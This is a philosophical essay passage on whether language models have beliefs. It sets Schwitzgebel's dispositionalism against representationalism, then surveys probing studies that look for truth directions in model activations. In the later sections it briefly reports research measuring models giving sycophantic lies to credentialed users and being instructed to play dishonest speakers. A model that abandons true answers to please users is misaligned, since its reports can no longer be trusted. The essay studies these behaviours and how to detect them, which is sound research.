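These excuses must have a limit, or we could credit anyone with any belief and explain away all the evidence against it. Schwitzgebel considers the suggestion that a failure is excusable if it occurs only in a narrow range of circumstances. Suppose Joe has beer in his fridge but doesn't tell his guest, because speaking would set off a bomb. Once the bomb is gone, he will act like a believer again. But if Joe understands the question, has no wish to lie, and says he has no beer, we would expect him to depart from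 the stereotype in many other ways too.

Schwitzgebel doesn't think this suggestion amounts to a rule. To apply it, we must already have a sense of which departures matter, which he thinks takes practised judgement. He points out that scientists' generalisations have exceptions of the same kind. For example, rivers erode the outer bank at a bend, but not if they are frozen. This is a fair defence, but relying on judgement means that the theory can't settle every disputed case by itself. If a person or machine matches half of the stereotype, two dispositionalists could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether to say that it believes P.

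### The alien and the dungarees

In his paper on superficialism, Schwitzgebel imagines an alien that finds an advertisement for plaid dungarees on our internet. It recoils and exclaims in its own language, using an adjective it regularly applies to things that repel it. It wouldn't buy a pair except as a joke, and it thinks less of anyone who chooses to wear them. It also has the feelings and draws the conclusions that a human with this opinion would. We can suppose that its inner architecture is as different from ours as it could be while still producing all this. Schwitzgebel expects most of us to say that the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous.

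He then imagines the reverse case, a creature whose inner architecture is as similar to ours as possible but which has no tendency to avoid plaid dungarees, to think badly of people who wear them or to agree with a friend who calls them hideous. He expects us to say that it lacks the belief. If both judgements are right, we base our judgements about belief on the dispositional profile when it doesn't match the architecture.

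Experience matters to these judgements too. If the alien behaved as if it found the dungarees hideous but felt delight, or heard only a trumpet in its mind, whenever it saw them, we would hesitate to say it had the belief. Schwitzgebel thinks people probably disagree about a creature that behaves normally but has no experiences at all.

Adam Pautz supports the same conclusion by arguing against the belief box. In *An Argument Against Fodorian Inner Sentence Theories of Belief and Desire*, he claims that any account of what it takes for a sentence to be in the box wrongly implies that, in certain cases, a person's beliefs and desires could change radically but in "secret".

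Schwitzgebel's second argument starts from why we care what people believe. If a friend is about to meet your new boyfriend, who wears plaid dungarees, you care what she thinks of them because you want to know what she will say and quietly feel. Her inner architecture matters to you only insofar as it supports these reactions. Suppose we discovered that your friends Trina and Jordan had the same dispositions, but that Trina had the usual human architecture and Jordan a very different one. We could say that Trina "believes" that plaid dungarees are hideous, while Jordan "schmelieves" it. But we would soon want a third word for what they have in common, and Schwitzgebel suggests "lululieve". We would use this word most of the time, especially about new acquaintances, whose inner architecture we wouldn't know. He concludes that lululieving is what we meant by believing all along, or should have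 meant.

The argument better supports a claim about what we should mean by "belief" than one about what we already mean. In the same paper, Schwitzgebel discusses the philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko, who holds that ordinary people think of beliefs as stored inner states that cause behaviour. Schwitzgebel accepts that people do tend to think this way, though they also tend to think of belief superficially. Our reaction to the alien therefore can't show that the ordinary concept of belief is purely superficial, so he has to argue that a superficial concept would serve us better.

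Schwitzgebel is probably right for everyday purposes, but a psychologist who wants to know why some people sort cards more slowly than others cares about exactly the facts he leaves out. He doesn't object to studying these facts, but he replies that the results belong to a science of humans, or of mammals, while a theory of belief should also cover aliens and any machines that turn out to believe things. The disagreement is partly about how general a theory of belief should be.

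### Four theses about inner representations

Schwitzgebel's most detailed attack on representationalism is his chapter *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, which came out in 2026 in *The Nature of Belief* (2026), an Oxford University Press collection that he edited with Jonathan Lewis-Jong. His target is what he calls "industrial-strength" representationalism, a view in the spirit of Fodor and Mandelbaum. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), an excerpt from the chapter's proofs, he attributes four theses to it:

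- Presence: in standard cases, a person who believes P has a representation with the content P somewhere in her mind.
- Discreteness: with rare or brief exceptions, that representation is either present or absent, and never 23% present.
- Kinematics: beliefs cause rational actions by interacting with desires, and cause new beliefs by interacting with other beliefs, because of their specific contents or structural features that go with those contents.
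- Specificity: each rational action or inference comes from retrieving particular representations, as opposed to others with closely related contents.

Someone can be a representationalist without accepting all four claims. For example, she might reject Discreteness because she thinks representations can fade. Schwitzgebel's objections therefore work best against people who take the idea of a mental store of sentences literally. They mainly show other representationalists how much of that idea they have to give up.

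### What sent Cynthia to the fridge

Schwitzgebel calls his first objection the Problem of Causal Specification. Ana's trip to the fridge was a short version of it. In the chapter, Cynthia wants a beer, and she has far more beliefs about it than Ana does. She believes that there is beer in the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door, that there are at least three bottles of it and that there is probably some beer where her roommate usually puts it. Schwitzgebel estimates that she has at least a billion such beliefs, supposing that a belief about the beer can vary in nine ways, such as the location, brand and number it mentions, with ten options for each, which gives 10⁹ combinations.

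According to Specificity, some exact set of these representations caused Cynthia to get off the couch, whether it contained one of them, 37, or 814,406. Schwitzgebel imagines a "brain-o-scope" that could detect which ones. Suppose you say that Cynthia went to the fridge because she believed there was beer in it, and the operator of the brain-o-scope replies that you are wrong, because she went there believing that there was Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door. Schwitzgebel finds this correction absurd, like insisting that exactly one sentence gives the true cause of the First World War.

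The correction is absurd, but a representationalist doesn't have to make it. If Cynthia stored only the sentence about Lucky Lager, she can still believe tacitly that there is beer in the fridge, because she could derive it at once. Both explanations would then be true, and the operator's would be more detailed. There could also be an exact fact about which sentence she retrieved, even if that seems odd, because people are often unaware of what goes on in their minds. For example, the participants in Reverberi's experiment didn't notice the 3 that made them quicker to respond to an 8.

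Another solution is to replace the billion sentences with one complicated representation. Cynthia might have something like a map of the kitchen, with the fridge and the beer marked on it, a blur where she is unsure of the exact position, and a label for the brand. Every sentence about the beer would then be a rough description of the same map.

Schwitzgebel objects that this abandons Presence, because the map contains no separate representation for each belief. The map also makes it hard to say what Cynthia believes. The angles of any triangle on the map add up to 180 degrees, but someone who knows no geometry doesn't believe this just because she has the map. And the map would be too big for working memory, which holds only a little information at once. If Cynthia uses only part of the map, we have the original problem of saying which part.

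The last of these objections is less serious than the original problem. A part of a map needn't have exact edges, so a representationalist may not have to choose between 37 items and 814,406. But a representationalist who says this gives up the strict form of Specificity and accepts that many different sentences describe Cynthia's state about equally well. Schwitzgebel says much the same about her dispositional profile, which he compares to a complex shape that people can sketch in different ways. His case is good against the view that the mind stores beliefs as separate items, but much weaker against the view that it represents the world with inner maps.

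### Stored beliefs and tacit beliefs

Representationalists have known since the late 1970s that people seem to have too many beliefs to store. If Cynthia believes there are fewer than 100 bottles of beer in her fridge, she presumably also believes there are fewer than 101, fewer than 102 and so on without end. The usual answer is that she stores a few core beliefs, such as "there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door", and the rest are tacit.

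Schwitzgebel argues that this answer makes Presence true of only a small minority of beliefs. Even leaving aside the endless beliefs about numbers, if Cynthia stored just 1% of her billion beliefs about the beer, she would have 10 million representations of one minor fact. So people who believe P must rarely store a sentence with exactly that content.

If the representationalist says that believing P usually means storing something from which one can swiftly derive P, people seem to have too many beliefs. A number is divisible by 3 only if its digits add up to a multiple of 3, so 112 is not divisible by 3, because 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Anyone who knows the rule can work this out in a moment, but before doing the sum, most people didn't believe it and were only disposed to believe it. Schwitzgebel adds that on this account, a person who stores two contradictory sentences may tacitly believe everything,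 because in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction.

The point about contradictions isn't very persuasive. People with contradictory beliefs don't infer arbitrary conclusions from them, so a conclusion isn't swiftly derivable for them just because it follows logically. The example of 112 is harder to answer. The representationalist could count only conclusions that a person draws without effort, which would include the beer in the fridge and exclude the sum. The boundary would be vague, but Schwitzgebel agrees that the boundary between believing something and being disposed to believe it is vague too. But then whether Cynthia tacitly believes P depends on what she is ready to conclude. For nearly all of her beliefs, the representationalist would be relying on a disposition, though one grounded in a stored representation.

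The distinction between core and tacit beliefs would be easier to defend if psychologists could detect it. Reaction times seem a natural test, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum already use them to study the form of people's thoughts. If Cynthia stores "there's beer in the fridge" and has to derive "there's Lucky Lager in the fridge", she should take slightly longer to answer a question about Lucky Lager than one about beer.

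In the 2025 excerpt, Schwitzgebel grants that this might be a start but doubts it would work. Cynthia might be slower because "Lucky Lager" takes longer to read, or because something else makes one question harder than the other. Brain scans are similarly hard to interpret, since regions involved in inference may be active for many reasons when someone thinks about what is in the fridge. He concludes that no evidence supports a sharp division between core and tacit beliefs, and that psychologists probably couldn't test for one with existing methods.

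An experimenter can avoid some of these difficulties by teaching people new facts, so that she knows which sentences they have read. In experiments from the 1970s, George Potts had people read about an ordering, for example that a bear was smarter than a hawk, the hawk smarter than a wolf and the wolf smarter than a deer. People generally judged pairs far apart in the ordering, such as the bear and the deer, faster and more accurately than the neighbouring pairs they had read about. If they had stored the sentences and derived the rest, they should have done better on the neighbouring pairs.

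This result supports Schwitzgebel's claim that a slow answer is not evidence that a belief is tacit. But reaction times can still be evidence of what people store, since the pattern suggests that they arranged the animals in a line. Schwitzgebel goes too far when he calls the division between core and tacit beliefs a "fake difference", because a difference can be real even if it is hard to measure and nobody needs it in daily life. But he has shown that representationalists rely on this division to keep their theory plausible and have little evidence for it.

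### Mixed and fading beliefs

Schwitzgebel's third objection, the Problem of Indiscrete Belief, is about people who only partly match a stereotype. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2008) describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when a black student makes a good point than when a white student does, and her bias affects her grading. She may know all this and want to change.

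Philosophers disagree about what people like Juliet believe. Some say she believes the races are equally intelligent and that her other reactions come from something less than belief. Others say she believes they aren't equally intelligent, or that she switches back and forth, or that she believes both at once. Schwitzgebel thinks they all wrongly assume that there must be a definite answer. If a man is brave on Tuesdays and cowardly on Wednesdays, we shouldn't call him simply brave or simply cowardly. Juliet is likewise in between believing and not believing.

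Schwitzgebel argues that Juliet's sincerity doesn't establish that she believes what she says, because belief differs from judgement, the passing event of taking something to be true. Juliet judges that the races are equally intelligent whenever she considers the question, but a belief is a lasting condition that also shows when she isn't considering it. A truth probe reads a language model's state at one moment, so by this standard it would at best detect something like a judgement.

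Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that the mind stores beliefs in separate fragments, which can contradict one another, and that the belief box was never meant to be a single container. The situation determines which fragment a person uses. Joseph Bendaña and Mandelbaum develop this idea further in *The Fragmentation of Belief* (2021), where they argue that anyone who thinks the mind processes stored information has to ask how that store is organised. On this view, Juliet stores both "the races are equally intelligent" and its opposite. She uses the first when she argues about the subject and the second when she looks around her classroom.

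Fragmentation explains another of Schwitzgebel's examples especially well. Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, and realises that he will need another route. The next two mornings, he drives to the bridge anyway. If the news about the bridge is in a fragment that he doesn't use while driving, we would expect him to make this mistake, and we would expect a note on the steering wheel to help more than a second email. Neither prediction follows just from describing Ben as in between believing and not believing that the bridge is closed.

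In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, Schwitzgebel discusses a man who says that women and men are equally intelligent but often reacts as if they weren't. If we are told that he believes both this and the opposite, we won't know what that means until someone explains when he acts one way and when he acts the other. Schwitzgebel argues that this explanation describes the man's dispositions, and that the claim that he has two beliefs adds nothing to it. The man may have two contradictory representations, but Schwitzgebel doesn't think a representation is a belief.

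Representationalists can use the fragmentation theory to answer the charge that they can't make sense of people like Juliet. But unless they specify in advance which fragments she has and what activates them, the theory could fit any mixture of reactions and would only redescribe what she does. A dispositionalist could also accept that the mind is fragmented and treat the fragments as the ground of Juliet's mixed profile. Both theories can therefore describe her, but the fragmentation theory has the better chance of explaining her.

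Forgetting raises a different difficulty, because it need not involve any conflict. Ludwig's lecture slides on the chapter, *Dispositionalism, Yay!*, describe Schwitzgebel's example of a student who learns that the Chinese philosopher Mengzi debated a man called Gaozi in a certain passage, then gradually forgets this over several decades. A representationalist can say that the representation is still there but has become harder to retrieve. In their entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) likewise note that some beliefs are easier to access than others, and that different prompts bring them to mind.

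Schwitzgebel replies that if people ever lose representations, this one must disappear at some moment, and it is hard to say when. If the student sincerely says that she doesn't know whom Mengzi debated, and can hardly ever recall the answer, it is strange to insist that she still believes it because some trace remains in her brain.

The question about the exact moment is a problem only for someone who accepts Discreteness. If the trace weakens gradually, there is no such moment. Schwitzgebel's point about the student's ignorance is stronger, because it applies however memory works. To avoid saying that she still believes it, the representationalist has to require that a believer can retrieve the representation easily enough, and how easily she can retrieve it is a disposition. Memory research may cause more trouble for the idea of storage. Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored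 Beliefs*, draws on it to argue that if believing something requires a special relation to a mental representation, people have no stored beliefs.

Being in between is also different from being unsure. Ana might be only 80% confident that there is beer in the fridge and still have every disposition that goes with that level of confidence. Rowbottom (2021), in *How can representationalism accommodate degrees of belief?*, argues that a theory like Fodor's can allow for degrees of confidence by appealing to people's dispositions to form representations and take attitudes towards them. He calls the result "dispositional representationalism". As with tacit and fading beliefs, representationalists solve the problem by bringing in dispositions, though they still put representations at the centre of the theory.

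### Belief without experience

Schwitzgebel's theory is awkward to apply to language models. In a blog post, *How We Will Decide that Large Language Models Have Beliefs* (2023), he says that their behavioural dispositions are limited, since they can only output text, and that they presumably have no experiences. He therefore asks whether they have belief*, which doesn't require experiences.

Schwitzgebel's paper on superficialism gives a slightly revised definition. A model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, and often relies on this when it is relevant to another question. It should rarely deny that Paris is the capital, claim not to know, or deny anything that plainly follows. When Paris being the capital implies something else relevant to its answer, the model should commonly output that too, or enter a state that makes it easier to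 output later. These dispositions should all be fairly stable unless the model receives new evidence. He deliberately leaves the definition vague, as he does with human belief.

In 2023, he thought that language models generally failed this test. He asked GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT, which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The answer is cobalt, but GPT-4 first said iron and then switched to technetium without explanation. It did much better on the capital of France. When he suggested that the capital was Nice, GPT-4 contradicted him, and it could recommend other places to a tourist who wanted to avoid the capital. He concluded that GPT-4 had no belief* about the element, but perhaps did believe* that Paris was the capital of France.

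He tried again in March 2025 with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It first answered iron, then listed the elements in the right order and ended by answering cobalt. He still concluded overall that models changed their answers too often, except on widely shared common knowledge. These are a few conversations with models that their developers have since replaced, so they illustrate how to apply the test better than they show what current models believe.

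Schwitzgebel expects people to find belief* useful, especially for robots. If a nursing robot goes to the drawer where the pills were yesterday, we will naturally say that it thinks they are still there. He also expects people to eventually drop the asterisk, so that "believe" comes to mean what he now calls believing*.

In the 2023 post, Schwitzgebel says that to find out whether a language model has the right cognitive dispositions, "we might after all need to crack open the hood". He then avoids this by treating behaviour as indirect evidence of those dispositions, as it was for people before scientific psychology. But the remark gives dispositionalists a reason to care about what researchers find inside a model with probes. If a model enters a certain state after reading that Paris is the capital of France, and that state makes it more likely to draw the right conclusions later, then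 finding the state is evidence that the model has one of the dispositions that make up the belief*.

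## Whether probes find a representation of truth

The argument against dispositionalism starts from the premise that probes find an internal state in language models that tracks truth. A probe can seem to find such a state when it is detecting something else, such as familiarity, and Levinstein and Herrmann ran some of the early experiments that showed how easily this happens. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, they then proposed accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as four conditions that an internal state should meet, at least to a fair degree, to count as belief-like.

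### Four conditions on a belief-like state

A state meets the accuracy condition if a probe that reads it usually classifies statements correctly. The reason is that beliefs should help explain why language models do their tasks so well, and true beliefs explain success better than false ones. The model needn't be right about everything. If we were trying to understand someone who spoke an unknown language, we would assume she was right about whether it was raining, but not about monetary policy. Levinstein and Herrmann would likewise test a model on plain facts that it has had every chance to learn.

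An accurate probe might still classify both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. It would fail the coherence condition, which requires consistent results for logically related sentences and for different wordings of one claim. For example, the probe should give the same result for "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup". Its results should also be consistent for combinations of claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Without this consistency, we couldn't say what the model took the world to be like.

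A probe can also be coherent without being accurate. For example, a probe could classify every sentence containing "not" as false and every other sentence as true. It would always give a sentence and its negation opposite labels, as a coherent probe should, but it would label only about half of the sentences correctly.

Uniformity requires that one way of reading the state work on every subject. Suppose a model encoded the truth of statements about cities along one direction and of statements about numbers along another. Researchers could fit an accurate and coherent probe for each subject, but neither probe would work on statements about medicine. Levinstein and Herrmann want uniformity mainly for practical reasons, since people would like to read a model's beliefs on questions they can't answer themselves. They accept that a model without uniformity might still track truth subject by subject,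 and that many theories of belief don't require an inner representation.

Finally, the model must use the state to work out what to output, because beliefs guide what a believer does. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man who forecasts share prices accurately by reversing the predictions of his uncle, who is always wrong. The accurate forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares based on his own bad predictions. Similarly, a probe might extract accurate classifications that the model never uses. This use condition belongs to the argument's second premise, that the model acts on the state, so the first premise depends on the other three conditions.

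### Probes with and without labels

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts, each labelled true or false. "The giant anteater uses walking for locomotion" is true, for example, and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" is false. They ran the statements through Facebook's OPT-6.7b and used a small neural network as the probe. To keep the probe from succeeding just by learning which cities are in which countries, they trained it on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, and it did fairly well.

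Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with LLaMA 30b, a larger model from Meta. Their best probes classified between 69% and 88% of the statements correctly, depending on the subject and the layer. The probes scored about 97% on an extra set about capital cities, but that set overlapped heavily with the training statements about cities.

Collin Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, did without labels. They reasoned that if a model represents a sentence as true, it should represent the sentence's negation as false. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), therefore looks for a direction along which sentences and their negations get opposite scores. Write x⁺ for a sentence, x⁻ for its negation, and p for the score between 0 and 1 that the probe gives to an activation. Each pair of sentences adds two penalties,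 or losses:

- consistency loss = (1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))²
- confidence loss = (the smaller of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻))²

The consistency loss is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. A probe could achieve that by giving every sentence a score of 0.5, and the confidence loss is there to prevent this. Training adjusts the probe until the average total loss is as small as possible. A few examples show how the losses behave:

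| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Training pushes the scores towards 0 and 1 no matter how unsure the model is, so they don't measure its confidence. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", since scoring a statement 0.01 and its negation 0.99 gives the same loss as the reverse. Researchers have to choose the "true" end afterwards, and because they can always swap the ends, the accuracy of a CCS probe never falls below 50%.

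Burns and colleagues often achieved more than 80% accuracy, slightly higher than the accuracy of the models' own answers. Their best average for a single model was 84.8%. But they tested only one model that processes text from left to right, as the models behind chatbots do. On that model, GPT-J, the average was 62.1%.

### Adding "not"

The statements that Azaria and Mitchell used contained almost no negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann wrote some, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They first trained probes on affirmative statements about other subjects. These probes were right 37% to 41% of the time on negated scientific facts and 43% to 56% of the time on negated statements about companies. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

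A probe that does worse than guessing must often be classifying a sentence and its negation alike. We would expect this if the probe responded to how well "earth", "orbit" and "sun" go together, since adding "doesn't" hardly affects that. Levinstein and Herrmann then made the test much easier by training new probes on the affirmative version of every test sentence, along with negated sentences about the other subject. Accuracy rose to between 53% and 63%, which is still poor.

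The CCS probes failed in a different way. Levinstein and Herrmann trained them on simple pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The losses were very low, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the average score was 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, though only about half the sentences in each group were true. The probe had learned to detect negation, so, much like the imaginary probe, it was coherent but inaccurate. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by subtracting each group's average activation from its activations, but that didn't work here.

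These experiments used one model and short sentences quite unlike the film reviews on which Burns and colleagues had tested their method. They show that good results on one kind of text don't establish that a probe detects truth. Language models could still have a representation of truth, since better probes might have found one.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) looked for a representation of truth in *The Geometry of Truth*. They used short, unambiguous statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", negated versions of these, and statements that joined two claims with "and". They found that the activations of true and false statements separate along a straight line. A direction fitted to one set of statements often also separated true from false statements with other subjects and structures. One of their methods was the subtraction of averages described earlier.

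The truth direction for affirmative statements about cities seemed to differ from the direction for negated ones. Marks and Tegmark suggested, as one possible explanation, that the models represent the truth of several types of statement but have no general feature for truth. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* treats this as weak evidence against uniformity.

### Properties that coincide with truth

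Researchers can easily add negations to their data, but Levinstein and Herrmann's deeper worry is that some properties will coincide with truth in any usable data. Researchers can label only statements that they are sure are true or false, which rules out "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices". The true statements that remain tend to be widely believed, found in textbooks and easy to check online. A probe could learn to detect any of these properties instead of truth, just as an image classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand might mistake a cow on a beach for a camel.

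Levinstein and Herrmann argue that CCS has this problem too, even though it doesn't use labels. The probabilities of any claim and its negation add up to 1, including the claim that a sentence is both true and commonly believed. The negation of that claim is that the sentence is false or not commonly believed. So a probe could detect this property rather than truth and still obey the laws of probability.

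That doesn't quite show that CCS would accept such a probe, because CCS compares a sentence with its negation. A true but obscure sentence isn't commonly believed, and its negation is false, so a probe for "true and commonly believed" should give both a low score. If both scores were 0.1, as in the last row of the table, the total loss would be high. CCS can therefore rule out this property if the training data include enough obscure truths. But it can't rule out the opinions of a confident and consistent person, however wrong she is, because she too would accept one sentence in each pair and reject the other.

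The objection that probes may detect a property that merely coincides with truth still applies. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that simple probes find consistent truth directions in capable models but not in weaker ones. It also acknowledges that the probes probably detect an overlap between objective fact and what people widely accept. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses another such property, being the answer that the instructions call for. If the instructions always call for the true answer when researchers collect a probe's training data, those data can't distinguish the two properties. More test data of the same kind won't help, so researchers need cases in which the true answer and the required answer differ.

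Some of these alternatives are easier to test than others. Marks and Tegmark tested whether their probes were only detecting how likely the text was. They trained a probe on text unrelated to facts, in which the last word was either likely or unlikely, and it was poor at separating true statements from false ones. To rule out that a probe detects what is commonly believed, researchers would need statements that most people get wrong and the model gets right, such as popular misconceptions that the model doesn't share.

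### Different layers and harder statements

Later work helps to explain some of the trouble with negation. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) probed every layer of four small models and found that the result depends on the layer. Most of the detailed results are for Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 32 layers.

Like most recent studies, this one measures success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0 means every false statement scores higher than every true one. In the invented model used earlier to explain probes, both true training statements scored higher than both false ones, so the AUROC was 1.

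Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, these probes classified new statements of the same type almost perfectly. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so a true statement like "The city of Paris is not in Australia" would have scored low. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way classified negated statements well.

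The activations contain two directions related to truth, one that reverses when a sentence contains "not" and one that stays the same. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounts for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the stable one for about 10%. By layer 12 they account for about a third each, and in the middle layers the stable direction accounts for more. So the early layers seem to encode something like whether Paris goes with France, and later layers seem to encode whether the whole sentence is true. This is much better evidence for the first premise than success on affirmative sentences alone, because a probe that detected only how well the words go together would misclassify negated sentences.

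It doesn't explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed, since those probes used layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model. The cause may be the older model, the type of probe or the sentences.

Poulis and colleagues also used statements that take more work to check. Some listed five cities and claimed that exactly two were in Germany. Others were sums such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48". Truth directions for these statements appeared in later layers than those for simple facts, and probes trained on simple facts worked less well as the number of steps increased. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly when the model only has to recall a fact.

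This counts against uniformity, but it is to be expected. A model can't represent whether a sum is correct before it has done the sum, just as most people have no belief about whether 112 is divisible by 3 until they add up the digits. It would be more worrying if the directions still differed after the model had worked out the answer. There is some sign of this, since the directions for sums and long lists stabilize less across layers than those for simple facts.

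### Frodo, flattery and dishonesty

The strongest evidence that truth directions are general comes from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026). They studied Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, using statements of five types: definitions, ordinary facts, logic ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C"), fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics, in which a speaker describes doing something right or wrong. There were 4,000 ethics statements and about 1,200 of each other type, with those 1,200 split evenly between true and false.

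When Ying and colleagues trained and tested a probe on the same type of statement, its AUROC was above 0.95. Probes trained on any one of the five types also worked well on the others. It is hard to think of a superficial property that statements about three-sided triangles, Frodo's journey and honest testimony to a jury share. However, another language model wrote most of the statements, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that it may have left subtle clues in the wording.

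The results for fiction also make it less clear that the probes detect truth about the world. A probe trained on facts gives higher scores to accurate statements about *The Lord of the Rings* than to inaccurate ones, even though Frodo never existed and, on most views, nobody believes that he literally carried a ring to Mordor. The model may process the sentence about Frodo as short for a true claim about what happens in the book. Or the probe may detect something broader than truth, such as whether a statement fits what the model has learned about its subject.

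The same probes failed on two further tests. In the first, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a user who had impressive qualifications and favoured a particular answer. If the model dropped its original answer for the user's, they counted this as a sycophantic lie. Probes trained on the five types of truth scored about 0.55 at separating these answers from ones the model didn't change. The failure is a little hard to interpret, because a model that gives up its first answer may be giving up a wrong one.

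For the second test, Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. They labeled false statements as honest, because the user expected them, and true statements as lies. With these labels, a probe for literal truth should score close to 0, and a probe for meeting the user's expectations should score close to 1. The probes again scored about 0.55, so they weren't reliably detecting either property.

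Ying and colleagues nevertheless found that one probe trained on all the types of data together worked well on all of them. They conclude that general truth directions exist, as do directions that work only for one or a few types, and that training on a single type fails to isolate the general ones.

A small example shows why this may not establish a single representation of truth. Suppose an invented model encodes facts in the first of two numbers and flattery in the second:

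| What the model is processing | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true factual statement | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| A false factual statement | (−2, 0) | −2 | −2 |
| An honest answer | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| A sycophantic answer | (0, −2) | 0 | −2 |

A probe trained on facts finds the direction (1, 0), which gives honest and sycophantic answers the same score. A probe trained on both facts and these answers finds (1, 1), which classifies everything correctly, but the model computes two unrelated things that only the probe combines. Ying and colleagues say that their general directions may be combinations of more specific ones. If so, the model satisfies uniformity only in the weak sense that someone with examples from every domain can build one probe for all of them.

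The division also depends partly on how developers train a model. In the 70-billion-parameter model before chat training, probes trained on four of the truth types reached 0.74 on sycophantic answers, compared with 0.62 in the chat version.

### Invented cities and medicines

A believer can lack an opinion on a question. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that the usual probes leave no room for this, because they place every statement on one line between true and false. They made up statements that no model could have learned anything about, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and mixed them with true and false statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. They ran all of these through 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

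In one study, researchers gave three common types of probe a way to abstain by adding a statistical procedure that marks a statement as neither true nor false unless exactly one of those labels fits. The probes still often classified statements about invented things, such as the location of Staakess, as definitely true or false. They also worked poorly when trained on one subject and tested on another. A model can hardly have an opinion about a place that doesn't exist, so the first result is strong evidence that these probes don't read the model's opinion.

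Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad introduced a probe that uses every token, not just the last, and has separate directions for "true", "false" and "neither". It was more accurate than simpler probes and transferred better between subjects, so the models' activations contain information that the simpler probes miss. Every statement in the "neither" group contained an unfamiliar name, so that direction might track unfamiliarity instead of the lack of an opinion. The two are different, because someone can know a city's name well without knowing what country it is in.

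They also point out that the labels record what people know, not what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model may have learned nothing about Bissau, or something wrong. If a probe still classifies the statement as false, it is correct as a probe for truth but mistaken as a probe for the model's belief.

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used similar statements to test how stable a probe's classifications are. They trained a probe on activations from 21 models, then trained it again after relabelling some fictional or invented statements as true. The share of real truths that the second probe no longer classified as true was below 2% for statements about cities, below 4% for medicines and below 8% for word meanings.

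These figures aren't comparable with the results Dies and colleagues got when they put a hundred fictional or invented statements before a question and asked the models directly. With invented statements about cities, the typical model stopped giving about half of the true answers it had given before. The probe figures look impressive beside that, but they come from a test that changed only the probe and left the models and their activations exactly the same. That test shows that true statements form a fairly compact group, which is hard to break up by changing other labels, but not that the group would stay together if text in the prompt changed the model's answers.

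### Opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", supplied each possible answer, and recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". They trained a probe to separate factual answers from non-factual ones on questions with no preceding conversation. They then checked whether factual answers still scored higher on the probe when the questions followed various conversations.

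In the simplest conversation, the user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. After a few exchanges, the probe scored non-factual answers higher than factual ones. *The Truth Was Never Gone* calls for cases like this, where the true answer and the required answer differ, and here the probe followed the required one. Lampinen and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and they added opposite-day examples to the training data so that the probe would have to find something more stable.

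The new probe worked on opposite day but not in longer conversations. For one of these, the researchers inserted a script, as if Gemma had written it, in which the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually claimed to be a god. Afterwards, factual answers to general science questions still scored higher than non-factual ones, but the order reversed for questions about the conversation's subject. The same happened after a conversation about whether the model was conscious, and when Gemma itself took part in a version of that conversation. In a script where two models argued about consciousness, the scores swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was.

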